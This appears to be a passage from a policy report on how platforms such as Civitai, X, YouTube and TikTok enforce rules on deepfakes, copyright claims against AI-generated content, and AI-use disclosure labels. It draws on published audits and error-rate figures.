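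The photographer Michael Grecco's lawsuit, which concerns conduct before the ruling, complicates the legal explanation. If Twitter, as X was then called, really did ignore all his notices, it exposed itself to substantial damages. The audit found that X honoured all 25 of its copyright notices, but this is compatible with Grecco's claim. Even if the 25 removals had been independent, that result would be consistent with X failing to act on up to about 11% of copyright notices, which could mean thousands of failures a year, since it receives more than 150,000. Legal exposure may lead a company to set up a removal system without making that system reliable.

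### Civitai's rules on real people

Civitai lets users share AI models that generate images, and the images themselves. It had about 3 million registered users in late 2024. Many of the models are small add-ons, known as LoRAs, that adapt an existing image generator to a particular style or person. Someone can make a LoRA from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

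Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 Civitai models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million total downloads by the end of 2024. Makers used the tag loosely, in one case for someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The paper's abstract describes such models as violations of the site's terms, but its closer reading shows that the terms were less clear. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive images of real people and disapproved of depicting anyone without consent. Much of what looks like lax enforcement was a gap in the rule, because the terms did not clearly forbid a model that could produce such images if the sample pictures on its page were not sexual or suggestive.

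Civitai did enforce its ban on photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no such models. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month. The legal explanation predicts this contrast, because sexual images of children are illegal in the US regardless of a platform's terms. However, the written rule was also much clearer for children, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the law alone.

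The law explains less about the gap between Civitai and Hugging Face, a general repository for AI models. Hugging Face prohibited any content published without the consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues sampled popular models from two widely used families and classed 4% of those on Hugging Face as deepfake models (197 of 5,158), compared with 18% on Civitai (1,884 of 10,191). Part of the difference comes from the sampling, because on Civitai they looked only at LoRAs, the usual format for deepfakes. The sites also attract different users. Hugging Face still hosted deepfake models despite its stricter rule, and the researchers suspected that the company was enforcing the rule reactively.

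#### Paid requests for deepfakes

Civitai also ran a marketplace of "bounties", in which one user offers money for a model or image and others compete to supply it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for a real person's likeness, 289 of them for a woman's.

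Civitai displayed a notice on some of these requests that only non-sexual, non-commercial images were allowed, with a way for the person depicted to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the 299 non-sexual requests but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%), where it mattered more. The sample of sexual requests is small, and it is unclear how Civitai decided where to put the notices. If it relied on users to declare that a request involved a real person, those who wanted sexual images had the most reason not to declare it, and the gap would reflect their concealment more than the company's choice.

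In August 2024, Civitai banned requests for real people altogether. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued, and some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. The paper does not report how many requests there were before and after the ban, so the ban may have had a large effect or almost none.

In May 2025, Civitai extended its stricter policy on real people from bounties to the whole site, although no court had ordered it to. The Take It Down Act became law the same month. It requires sites to remove published intimate images after someone reports them, but not to delete models that could produce such images.

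Pressure from payment companies is a plausible alternative explanation. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream payment processor withdrew. They do not show that the processor prompted the new rule, and the timing fits the Act about as well. But a processor would probably have had leverage, because deepfakes brought in little money and card payments supported the whole business. The celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in tips. At the average price of a non-sexual bounty, $5.30, the 323 requests for real people would have been worth about $1,700, not counting any payments outside the system. A company in that position could easily decide that the deepfake income was not worth the risk, whatever the law required.

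Payment pressure also has limits. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which sites and creators who lost one source of income usually found another, such as minor advertising networks or payments made elsewhere. Losing a supplier can lead a company to change its rules while the material stays in circulation, as the closure of MrDeepfakes suggests.

### Whose complaints get a response

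There is little direct evidence that platforms listen to record labels, celebrities and reporters and ignore everyone else, as many people suspect. The X audit offers a partial answer. Its complainants had accounts with no photos, posts or history, yet all 25 of their copyright reports succeeded within about a day. Complainants using the copyright route needed to submit a complete form, but they did not need to be famous. The audit did not address whether a film star's nudity report would have fared better than an unknown woman's.

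Celebrities have clearly influenced lawmakers. Axios describes Paris Hilton's campaigning and Melania Trump's endorsement as crucial to the passage of the Take It Down Act. The Justice Department's seizures also concerned famous women. That may show favouritism, but prosecutors had practical reasons to start with famous victims, who are easy to identify and appeared in many images on the sites. Both examples concern governments, and neither shows that platforms answer celebrities' complaints sooner.

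Money and staff probably matter most before anyone files a complaint. An actress with a lawyer can have someone search for models that bear her name, while a woman with a few thousand followers may never learn that one exists. Even someone who knows about an image has to find the right form. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid removal services can push platforms' free forms down the search results, according to Indicator. Techdirt expects paid agents to become a growth industry under the Act. If platforms published how many requests each agent filed and how quickly they handled them, outsiders could see whether people who can pay get faster service.

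Large rights holders also have matching tools and channels for sending notices in bulk. Their complaints got "I Run" taken down, but the case cannot show how much their standing helped, because no unknown singer sent the same notices about the same song.

Cases in the press are even less informative. When a fake image disappears soon after a reporter asks a platform about it, readers learn about one item the reporter chose, but not how many similar reports from ordinary users the platform handled that week. A better test would be to send matched complaints about the same kind of image from an unknown user, a lawyer, a celebrity's agent and a journalist. No published audit appears to have done this for AI-generated content.

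### Limits of the legal explanation

The law seems to have determined how much X did in response to copyright reports, as well as whether it responded. Before the main audit, Li and colleagues checked whether a report about one copy of a picture would lead X to remove another. X left the other copy up, even when the same account had posted both. Section 512 required no more. Under the Take It Down Act, leaving up a copy of a reported intimate image could now be a violation.

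When a large American platform receives a specific complaint, the complaint's legal basis is the best predictor found so far of whether the platform will respond, though the evidence comes largely from one audit. Legal basis predicts responses less well when a real penalty is less likely, which is why 4chan and Meta can behave so differently under the same statute. Forecasting enforcement requires knowing who can bring a case against the company, how likely they are to do so, and what the company stands to lose.

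Legal exposure predicts the least a platform will enforce, but it does not explain why some platforms removed intimate images before they had to, why Hugging Face wrote a stricter rule than Civitai, or why LinkedIn demoted lawful AI slop. Users, suppliers and payment companies are more likely causes of those decisions. For content that nobody has reported, US law creates so little exposure that legal risk alone would lead almost no platform to act. Any proactive enforcement must therefore have some other cause.

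## How often complaints and automated filters are wrong

When Li and colleagues reported 25 AI-generated pictures to X as copyright infringement, X removed them all and gave no sign of checking who owned them. If a platform removes content without checking the complaint, its removals are only as accurate as the complaints it receives. Most research on the accuracy of complaints predates generative AI. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, lists studies of the accuracy of takedown notices that date from 2006 to 2021.

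### Copyright notices

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) gives the most detailed account of the American system. It draws on two samples of real notices and on survey and interview responses from more than three dozen participants, including online services and rights holders. Some services admitted removing material when they doubted the complaint, because they feared liability if they left it up. The services also rarely received counter-notices from uploaders.

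The larger sample, which Karaganis and Urban (2015) describe in *The rise of the robo notice*, consisted of about 1,800 requests drawn from the 108 million that Google Search received over six months in 2013. Software had generated most of them. The researchers compared each request with the page it targeted and considered nearly 30% questionable.

The problems with "questionable" requests vary widely in seriousness. In 4.2% of requests, the page clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests targeted the wrong material. Another 15.4% raised doubts about whether the notice met the requirements of section 512, for instance because it did not identify the material properly, but such a notice may still concern a real infringement.

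Critics used this distinction against the study. A post on a University of Akron blog points out that the 4.2% amounts to about 77 notices, some of them ambiguous because a web page can change after somebody reports it. That is a fair objection, but the review could also undercount wrong notices, because a reader who compares a notice with a page can see that a film's title is wrong but not that the sender never owned the film.

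According to a critique from Nova Southeastern University, Google helped fund the research, and the finding that 30% of notices were bad is hard to reconcile with Google's 97% compliance rate. Both figures can be right, because the compliance rate counts every notice Google complied with, including mistaken ones.

The smaller sample consisted of notices to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses. The researchers considered 72% of these questionable, but one prolific sender accounted for much of the total, and without her notices the share was 36.8%. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) explain that the problems in automated notices were mostly with identifying the work, while small senders more often had no good copyright claim. Better matching software would therefore help with misidentified works but do little about weak claims.

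Nobody appears to have repeated this coding on recent notices, though there are far more of them. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, about 23 times the 2013 rate. Many concerned pages that Google had never listed. Those requests don't remove any lawful content, but they show that some senders no longer check whether a page is listed before asking Google to remove it.

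### Why hosts remove too much and users seldom object

Hosts have a legal incentive to remove whatever somebody reports, and uploaders may not object because they do not understand the procedure or fear ending up in court. Fiala and Husovec (2018) recreated both problems in a laboratory experiment and tested a remedy that let creators take disputes to an independent body. Hosts removed significantly less lawful material once this body existed. Creators also brought more successful complaints, but mainly when it was fairly easy to tell who was right.

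That last result means the remedy would help less with AI-generated content. An outside body could quickly recognise that a folk song is in the public domain, but would find a dispute over a cloned voice much harder to settle. The experiment also used artificial stakes, so it is better evidence about which incentives matter than about how much a real platform would change. The EU has since adopted a similar arrangement in Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, which lets users take moderation disputes to certified outside bodies and generally requires a platform that loses to pay the fees.

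Takedown notices may also reduce how much people post later. Nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had received copyright takedown requests posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterwards, according to an analysis listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). The researchers had not yet analysed the tweets' content, so some of the lost posts may have been infringing.

YouTube's own figures are newer and more detailed. The table covers removal requests from July to December 2023, with request counts from YouTube's *Transparency Report*. A request counts as abusive if YouTube's reviewers thought the sender was probably lying about ownership.

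| Tool | Requests | Led to removal | Rejected as abusive | Removals that drew a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 1.5 million | 86.3% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool (limited access) | 2.2 million | 94.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise web form (limited access) | 3.4 million | 98.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The public form attracts by far the most abuse. YouTube mentions companies that try to suppress criticism, creators who report rivals, and "backdaters", who pretend to have made something before its real author did. The 6.2% includes only the deliberately false claims that reviewers caught, so any they believed are counted in the 86.3%.

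Counter-notices are less rare on YouTube than Urban and colleagues found elsewhere. By 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the public form, or just over 267,000, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. But in the 2023 data, YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notices to the person who complained and rejected 75.8%.

Many of those refusals were surely right. YouTube gives the example of an uploader whose only defence was that they had credited the copyright owner, which does not amount to permission. Yet YouTube also requires uploaders to explain clearly why they have the right to use the material, whereas section 512 requires only a sworn statement that they believe the removal was a mistake. The company says that it is "not a court of law" and cannot decide who owns a work. In practice this caution favours the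 complainant, because the video stays down when YouTube declines to pass on the objection.

### Content ID claims and disputes

Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims on YouTube in 2025, or 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, TorrentFreak reports. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of those claims (0.51%) and won 67.42% of the disputes.

Supporters of filters can point to the first percentage and critics to the second. Multiplied together, they show that uploaders got about 8.7 million claims released in one year, or 0.35% of the total. This is the part of the error rate that anyone can see. If *d* is the share of claims that uploaders dispute, *w* the share of disputed claims that are wrong, and *u* the share of undisputed claims that are wrong, the full error rate is:

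*dw* + (1 − *d*)*u*

Nobody outside YouTube knows *u*, the share of undisputed claims that are wrong. It matters much more than the other two variables because it applies to 99.49% of claims. If *u* were 1%, there would be 33.6 million wrongful claims in 2025 instead of 8.7 million.

There are good reasons to think that *u* is above zero. In more than 90% of cases, the claimant leaves the video up and takes its advertising revenue, which for most videos is too little to be worth disputing. The claimant, not YouTube, reviews a dispute first and has 30 days to do it. Appealing is also risky. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* warns that a claimant who rejects an appeal can request the video's removal, and that a valid request puts a strike on the channel.

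Uploaders can also clear a claim without contesting it. They can cut out the music, and since November 2026 those outside the European Economic Area have been able to replace it with an AI-generated instrumental, according to *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026). Some uploaders may do this even when the claim is false, which makes the claim look valid in the statistics.

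In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Yet 54% of all appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage, succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so those who gave up would probably have won less often, but it is unlikely that all of them were in the wrong.

The share of disputes that uploaders win may overstate how often claims are wrong, because YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant doesn't answer in time. A claimant may let a claim expire because it was false or because it wasn't worth defending. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) cites a small study of 29 successful disputes in which claimants explicitly released eight claims and let the other 21 expire. Some of the 8.7 million released claims may therefore have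 been valid.

People don't seem to be more careful than the software. In 2024, YouTube uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual copyright claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The manual claims may have been harder to judge, since people handle what the software cannot match.

### What an audit of Content ID found

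Arnórsson and colleagues avoided the problem of undisputed errors by uploading music whose status they already knew. They put the music in private, blank-screen videos and recorded which videos Content ID claimed. Their paper is a preliminary draft, so its figures may change.

Content ID claimed 54.7% of a sample of 4,000 half-minute clips from copyrighted commercial recordings. When it made a claim, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. The software is evidently good at recognising music in its database, so most of the clips it missed probably came from recordings that were not in it or whose owners had chosen not to enforce their rights.

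After adjusting for country of registration, Content ID claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major label groups and 57% of those from independent labels. The gap was widest for obscure recordings. Independent labels may lack access to the system, may not want to pay an intermediary for it, or may expect too little income to bother. The audit does not show which of these reasons apply.

The other sample, used to test for false claims, contained 790 recordings of classical works that were long out of copyright. The performances were released under Creative Commons licences that YouTube's policy excludes from Content ID, so none should have drawn a claim, but 359 (45.4%) did. The system usually recognised the composition but matched it to the wrong recording. For example, it might mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for another musician's 2010 recording. One claimant appeared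 in 81 of the 417 claims. Some claims credited the wrong composer, including one that listed a Haydn piece as Bartók's. The researchers regard the pattern as consistent with false ownership claims.

An earlier abstract of *Out of Tune?*, the audit by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, gives both the false-claim rate and the miss rate as 45% but omits that the false claims come from classical music. Readers could easily conclude that nearly half of all Content ID claims are wrong, but classical music is an unusually hard case because hundreds of orchestras have recorded the same notes.

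Suppose that 98% of uploads with music contain something an owner may claim and 2% resemble the classical sample. At the audit's rates, 100,000 uploads would lead to about 53,600 correct claims on the first group and 900 mistaken claims on the second, so 1.7% of the claimed videos would be mistakes. A filter can therefore wrongly claim almost half of the freely usable music it scans and still be right in about 98% of its claims. If that 1.7% applied to all the claims made in 2025, about 42 million would be wrong.

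The researchers tested only whether the music was free to use. They did not test whether Content ID would claim fair uses, such as a parody or a lecture that quoted a protected song.

### Filters under Article 17

Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive came close to requiring large services in Europe to filter uploads this way, and critics predicted that lawful videos would disappear. YouTube published its first copyright report in December 2021, six months after EU countries were due to put the directive into national law. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million claims in the first half of 2021 and won 60% of the disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. Paul Keller, a copyright policy specialist, argued in Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* that the figures proved overblocking was real.

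YouTube's worldwide totals showed that filters make millions of mistakes, but not that Article 17 causes them. Content ID, YouTube's filter, dates from 2007, and most of the period the totals cover came before the deadline for implementing Article 17. Most of the claims led to a loss of revenue rather than a blocked video. The share of disputes that uploaders win has since risen to 67%, which could reflect worse claims, more careful disputes or more claimants who don't reply.

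Little other direct evidence exists. Measuring the effect of Article 17 would require comparing the same service's error rates before and after a country adopted it, or across countries that adopted it at different times. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

National laws differ in how they treat disputed uploads. German law presumes that certain short uses are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of a song or film, if the uploader takes less than half of the work and combines it with other material. The platform must generally leave such a video up while it considers the owner's complaint. This protects many quotations and memes from automatic blocking, but it doesn't protect someone who uploads a whole public-domain piece that a company has wrongly registered.

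Article 17 of the directive makes a service responsible for works about which *any* rights holder has supplied the necessary information, but only 7,626 organisations had access to Content ID in 2025. Smaller owners can use other tools, such as the public form, though the gap between major and independent labels in the Content ID audit suggests that these are a poor substitute.

In the same audit, Arnórsson and colleagues checked whether claims were limited to countries where the music was still under copyright. They examined claims on early twentieth-century compositions that were all still protected in the EU. Of the claims on compositions already free to use in the US, 49% still applied there. Owners seem to set the territory for a composer's whole catalogue instead of checking each piece. A filter that uses this data can apply European copyright to American viewers, and better audio recognition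 would not prevent that.

### False claims by producers of AI content

Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and later put it on YouTube, where it drew 125,000 views. In October 2026, she found that YouTube had removed it after a complaint from Media Nov Records. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, describes her attempts to get it back.

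The song is in the public domain and she had her original recordings. She filed two counter-notices, but YouTube rejected both, saying it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason and that she should contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. Media Nov did not answer her emails or calls.

Media Nov withdrew the complaint within minutes of Gault's email, and YouTube restored the video about a day later, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company's explanation was that the video had no views and had earned no revenue. It said it ran 500 YouTube channels. The four that 404 Media examined each held hundreds of videos of looping electronic music over AI-generated pictures. The company's website dates it to 1996, but the Irish company register gives October 2025.

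Media Nov did not say which work in its catalogue had matched Shokin's recording. The match may have been an honest error, because a sample company had sold her recording to producers without her knowledge, and dozens of tracks contained her voice. If one of those tracks was in Media Nov's catalogue, matching software could have mistaken the original for a copy. But a person who listened to both or checked the upload dates would have had reason not to proceed.

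She could not use the Content ID dispute process, which uploaders win two times out of three, because this was a removal request that came with a strike against her channel. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer quoted by Novaknown, says that many platforms restore a video when the uploader claims to have the rights, because this carries no risk for them. YouTube instead judged her reasons itself, though it lacked the facts to judge them well.

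A single case can't show how common such claims are, but it does suggest that publicity works where the formal procedure fails, which many creators already believe. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analysed 135 videos in which YouTubers complained publicly about copyright enforcement, and false claims came up repeatedly. Uploaders who can attract an audience or a reporter have a way to appeal that others lack.

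Murphy Campbell, the folk singer who found AI-generated tracks on her Spotify profile, had a related problem on YouTube. Music Business Worldwide reports that in March 2026, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through the distributor Vydia but never made them public. Content ID matched them to Campbell's videos, and YouTube told her that she was now sharing her revenue with the music's owners. The songs included "In the Pines", which dates from the 1870s or earlier.

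Vydia released the claims and banned the uploader. It said 0.02% of its more than six million claims were invalid, according to a report from The Verge that Daily AI News reposted. That is about 1,200 claims, counting only those that somebody discovered. The person behind the claims may not have made the AI tracks.

False claims on public-domain music predate generative AI, but AI makes it easier to build a catalogue from which to make them. A producer can register each new version of a folk song, and YouTube acknowledges that one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover, which led to a claim against NASA. Generated music made from similar loops could also lead to invalid claims, as YouTube already finds with songs built on a shared, licensed beat.

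*YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube added claims over AI likenesses to its system in August 2026, along with four categories of dispute. A successful claim blocks the video but puts no strike on the channel. The claimant cannot take a share of the revenue, so people lack the financial motive they have for making false music claims. They may still make false likeness claims to suppress critical videos. YouTube has published no error rates for likeness claims.

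### Who can complain about copies of AI output

Wholly AI-generated material may have no owner in the US. The music distributor RouteNote recounts a case about an image that the inventor Stephen Thaler generated with his own system. A federal judge called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. Nobody can send a valid copyright notice about copies of a track that has no owner.

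A platform will rarely know that a takedown notice claims an AI-generated work. Section 512 does not require the sender to disclose how the work was made or to register it with the Copyright Office before sending the notice. The sender must swear that they have the owner's authority, but someone who typed a prompt and paid for a music generator may sincerely believe that the result is theirs. *Lenz* protects senders who sincerely believe this, and the belief is hard to disprove while the law on AI authorship remains unsettled.

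Mixed works are even harder. If a producer owns a song's lyrics but not its AI-generated drum part, Content ID could match either one, and the claim would look the same to the uploader.

Ownership is clearer in a dispute like Shokin's. Anyone may record "Bre Petrunko", and Shokin's performance gives her rights in her own recording. Someone who generates another version with AI gains no right to have hers removed, whatever rights they have in their own. No court seems to have decided what a platform should do with a notice based on AI output that may have no owner. Platforms could sensibly start by asking senders which parts a person made, though dishonest senders could lie about that too.

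### Complaints and filters compared

No study has measured the error rates of complaints and automated filters on the same set of uploads. The table lists the closest available copyright figures, which have different denominators.

| Measure | Complaints | Automated matching |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 4.2% of requests in the 2013 Google sample named the wrong work. YouTube rejects about 6% of web-form requests as probable lies. | Uploaders got 0.35% of Content ID claims released in 2025. Content ID claimed 45% of the freely usable classical recordings in the audit. |
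| Missed violations | Everything that nobody reports, which nobody has counted | 45% of protected recordings in the audit, but only about 6% of those from major labels |
| Speed of action | Hours or days after someone finds the item | Often before publication |
| Time to correct a mistake | At least 10 business days after YouTube accepts a counter-notice, unless the claimant withdraws | Up to 30 days for a dispute, then up to 7 for an appeal |
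| Usual harm from a mistake | The video disappears and the channel gets a strike | The claimant receives the advertising revenue |

Automated filters are faster than complaints and miss less of the material in their databases. The figures do not show which method produces fewer wrongful claims. Content ID has a lower visible error rate, but uploaders object less often to a claim that costs them three dollars than to a removal that threatens their whole channel. The difference in harm also depends on copyright owners, who could tell Content ID to block every match.

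Complaints and automated filters have more in common than the table suggests, because Content ID acts on information that owners supply. A reference file is in effect a complaint that its owner makes once, in advance, against every future upload that matches. If the owner is honest and keeps the records up to date, this saves a lot of searching. If not, the same false statement produces repeated claims that each uploader has to contest separately, whereas a false notice usually affects one video or a handful.

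The two systems also differ in who pays. Under notice and takedown, rights holders pay to search for infringing copies, which is hardest on those who work alone. With a filter, the platform pays for the technology, and the large rights holders who have access to it benefit most. YouTube has paid rights holders more than $12 billion through its Content ID filter, but independent musicians may have to give an intermediary a share of their earnings to take part.

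Uploaders bear much of the burden of mistakes under both systems. Platforms could shift some of it by withholding a claimant's revenue after repeated false claims, or by having a person review any counter-notice that involves a public-domain work. YouTube terminates tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. But Shokin still spent weeks trying to reach someone who would listen to her recording, in a dispute that Media Nov could end with one email.

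## What reactive enforcement does to disclosure of AI use

Media Nov could have Samantha Shokin's video taken down by claiming to own something in it. A missing AI label rarely gives anyone a comparable claim. If an uploader posts an AI-generated street interview without a label, it may mislead a million viewers, but none of them loses money or a legal right, and the people in the interview do not exist. Viewers who think the clip is real have no reason to report it, and those who recognise it as AI have little reason to, since they already know what the label would have told them.

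Disclosure rules matter most for content that harms nobody in particular, and a platform that waits for complaints will hear about very little of it. Some unlabelled clips have an identifiable victim, such as a singer whose voice they copy, but the victim will usually want the clip removed and can complain about the copying under other rules.

### The cost of an honest label

Uploaders who disclose AI use may lose reach or income. Viewers may skip the post, and several platforms now demote or demonetize such content. Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, and YouTube is excluding fully AI-generated music from subscription payouts. Where a platform relies on uploaders to identify this content, they can keep their reach or income by hiding AI use. Demotion and demonetization can therefore make a disclosure rule harder to enforce.

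Let *d* be what a label costs the uploader, *b* the chance that the platform catches an undisclosed item, and *p* the penalty. An uploader who discloses loses *d* for certain. One who conceals loses *d* + *p* with probability *b*, because the platform adds the label anyway and then imposes the penalty. Disclosure pays when *d* is no more than *b*(*d* + *p*), which means:

*p* ≥ *d*(1 − *b*)/*b*

If a label costs $20 in lost income, the penalty must be about $47 when the platform catches 30% of undisclosed items and $380 when it catches 5%.

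Most platforms fall far short of this. Gao and colleagues found that the usual response to a missing label is to add one, so *p* is zero and concealment never leaves an uploader worse off. The few platforms that describe penalties for repeated failures have a better chance of deterring prolific accounts. An account that posts 100 undisclosed clips a month at a 5% detection rate saves about $1,900 but is caught about five times. A suspension that costs the account more than $1,900 would outweigh those savings. Steam has an easier task, since its reviewers can compare a developer's disclosure with the game before release.

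### When a platform would want a disclosure rule

The simple formula takes the rule and the penalty as given. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) ask when a revenue-seeking platform would choose to have such a rule and how strictly it would enforce it.

In the model, each creator makes one item, and the platform keeps a fixed share of what it earns. An item made by hand has a quality of 1. An AI-generated item has quality *v*, which may be higher or lower, and costs less to make. Earnings rise with quality, but viewers who see an AI label value the item at *fv*. The fraction *f* is between 0 and 1, and is lower for creators whose audiences care more about authenticity. If the platform exposes a creator who concealed AI use, viewers' loss of trust multiplies the item's value by a further fraction, *k*.

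Before commission and production costs, an AI-generated item earns its creator:

- *fv* with disclosure;
- *b*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*v* with concealment.

If *k* is 1, so that exposure causes no extra loss of trust, comparing the two lines gives the simple formula, with *d* equal to *v*(1 − *f*). If *k* is lower, a smaller penalty is enough, because the loss of trust is also a deterrent. Suppose that a video earns $100 without a label, $80 with an honest one and $64 after exposure. At a 30% detection rate, the necessary penalty is $31, compared with $47 if *k* were 1.

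Where some creators avoid AI, some disclose it and some conceal it, the choice depends on their audience. Creators whose viewers most dislike AI make their content by hand, those whose viewers hardly mind it use it and disclose it, and those in between use it and conceal it. Voluntary labels therefore appear mainly on content whose viewers care least whether AI was used.

The platform's best penalty for concealing AI use depends on how good AI-generated content is. While quality is fairly low, the platform sets a penalty that deters all concealment. As quality rises, it tolerates some concealment, because full deterrence would also drive away content that earns money. Once AI content is good enough, the platform drops the penalty.

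Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that is right 60% of the time, a 30% commission and a *k* of 0.8. If AI also halves production costs, their formulas give full deterrence up to a quality of 1.3 and no penalty above about 1.9. But the platform gains from a disclosure rule only when quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Above that range, it would rather have no rule. If a law required one anyway, the platform in their model would enforce it weakly and, for very good AI content, not at all.

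In the model, the platform also has little reason to improve its detector under a disclosure rule. Better detection doesn't affect profit while AI content is weak, and it reduces profit once AI content is good because more of the platform's best-earning items get labeled. Creators as a group always earn less under the rule. Viewers see less undisclosed AI content, but average quality rises only if AI-generated items are worse than handmade ones.

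These results rest on the strong assumption that viewers value concealed AI content at its full quality as long as nobody exposes it. Because deception itself harms no one in the model, the model can show what is profitable for a platform but not whether labels would make the public better off. It also assumes that the detector is right more than half the time, and real platforms have often done worse.

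### Platforms that failed to read AI marks

Indicator tested platforms' labelling of AI-generated content in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to identify such material, but they correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

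For the audit it published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in the previous round, and Google had become more consistent about adding C2PA metadata. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two rounds used different mixes of generators.

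IPTC worked out which marks each platform seemed to read. OpenAI and Google put their marks in C2PA metadata but use different versions of the standard. Meta's generator used an older photo-metadata tag instead. The table combines IPTC's account with Indicator's overall rates.

| Platform | OpenAI's marks | Google's marks | Meta's marks | Share of all items labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Read | Read | Missed | 67% |
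| Pinterest | Read | Missed | Read | 67% |
| YouTube | Read | Not reported | Missed | About 50% |
| TikTok | Not reported | Not reported | Missed | About 33% |
| Instagram | Apparently missed | Apparently missed | Read in some cases | 14% |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the marks of two out of three companies, which would explain why both labelled two thirds of the items. Each could have done well on the rest without a better detector, by copying what the other was already doing. Indicator reported that the device used for the upload also affected the result, so some marks may have been lost during the upload.

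This is strong evidence that technical limits don't explain why marked files go unlabeled, but it is weaker evidence about motive. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that the findings suggest disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Low priority fits the revenue view, but also a large company where no single team is responsible for a minor feature. Pinterest, which sells no leading image generator, had no obvious commercial reason to read Meta's marks but not Google's.

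### Uploaders who did not disclose

Indicator's audits used files that the auditors had made, so they cannot show how often ordinary uploaders disclose AI use. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation AI Forensics, examined real posts. In June 2025, the researchers searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #pope, from accounts set up in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently reviewed the top 30 results of each search without seeing any labels. They judged by eye whether posts were AI-generated, because the researchers considered no automatic detector reliable enough for blurry, mixed footage.

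About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. On June 16, 58% of those videos had no label or other disclosure, compared with 41% ten days later. Instagram's results contained only 13 AI-generated posts, and three had labels.

Uploaders had added all but one of the TikTok labels in the sample, although TikTok had told EU regulators that it labelled more than 4 million AI-generated videos within a year. That figure may be accurate for a service that large. The uploaders of the unlabelled videos had not disclosed their use of AI. Whether TikTok was also at fault depends on whether the files still contained metadata when they arrived, which the researchers could not see.

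Some of the unlabeled posts broke no rule. TikTok required disclosure only for realistic scenes and people, and Meta did not ask users to label still images. But more than 80% of the AI imagery was photorealistic, so TikTok's rule should have covered most of the videos there. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI and real footage carried a disclosure, compared with 53% of wholly AI-generated videos. The makers of mixed videos may have doubted that the rule applied to them.

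Even a proper disclosure could be hard to find. TikTok accepted a hashtag, which viewers might see only if they expanded the description. Instagram often put its label behind an extra tap and left it off the website.

Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. This is weak evidence against the idea that honest uploaders lose reach, because the uploaders chose which videos to label, and the model predicts that creators disclose when they expect their viewers not to mind. A fairer test would add labels at random to similar videos and compare their reach, which TikTok could do far more easily than outsiders.

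Most of the undisclosed content also came from a small part of TikTok. Of the 140 different AI-generated videos in the sample, 121 were posted by accounts whose ten most recent posts were all AI-made. TikTok could check such accounts without examining every upload, and penalties for repeated failures to disclose AI use would suit them well.

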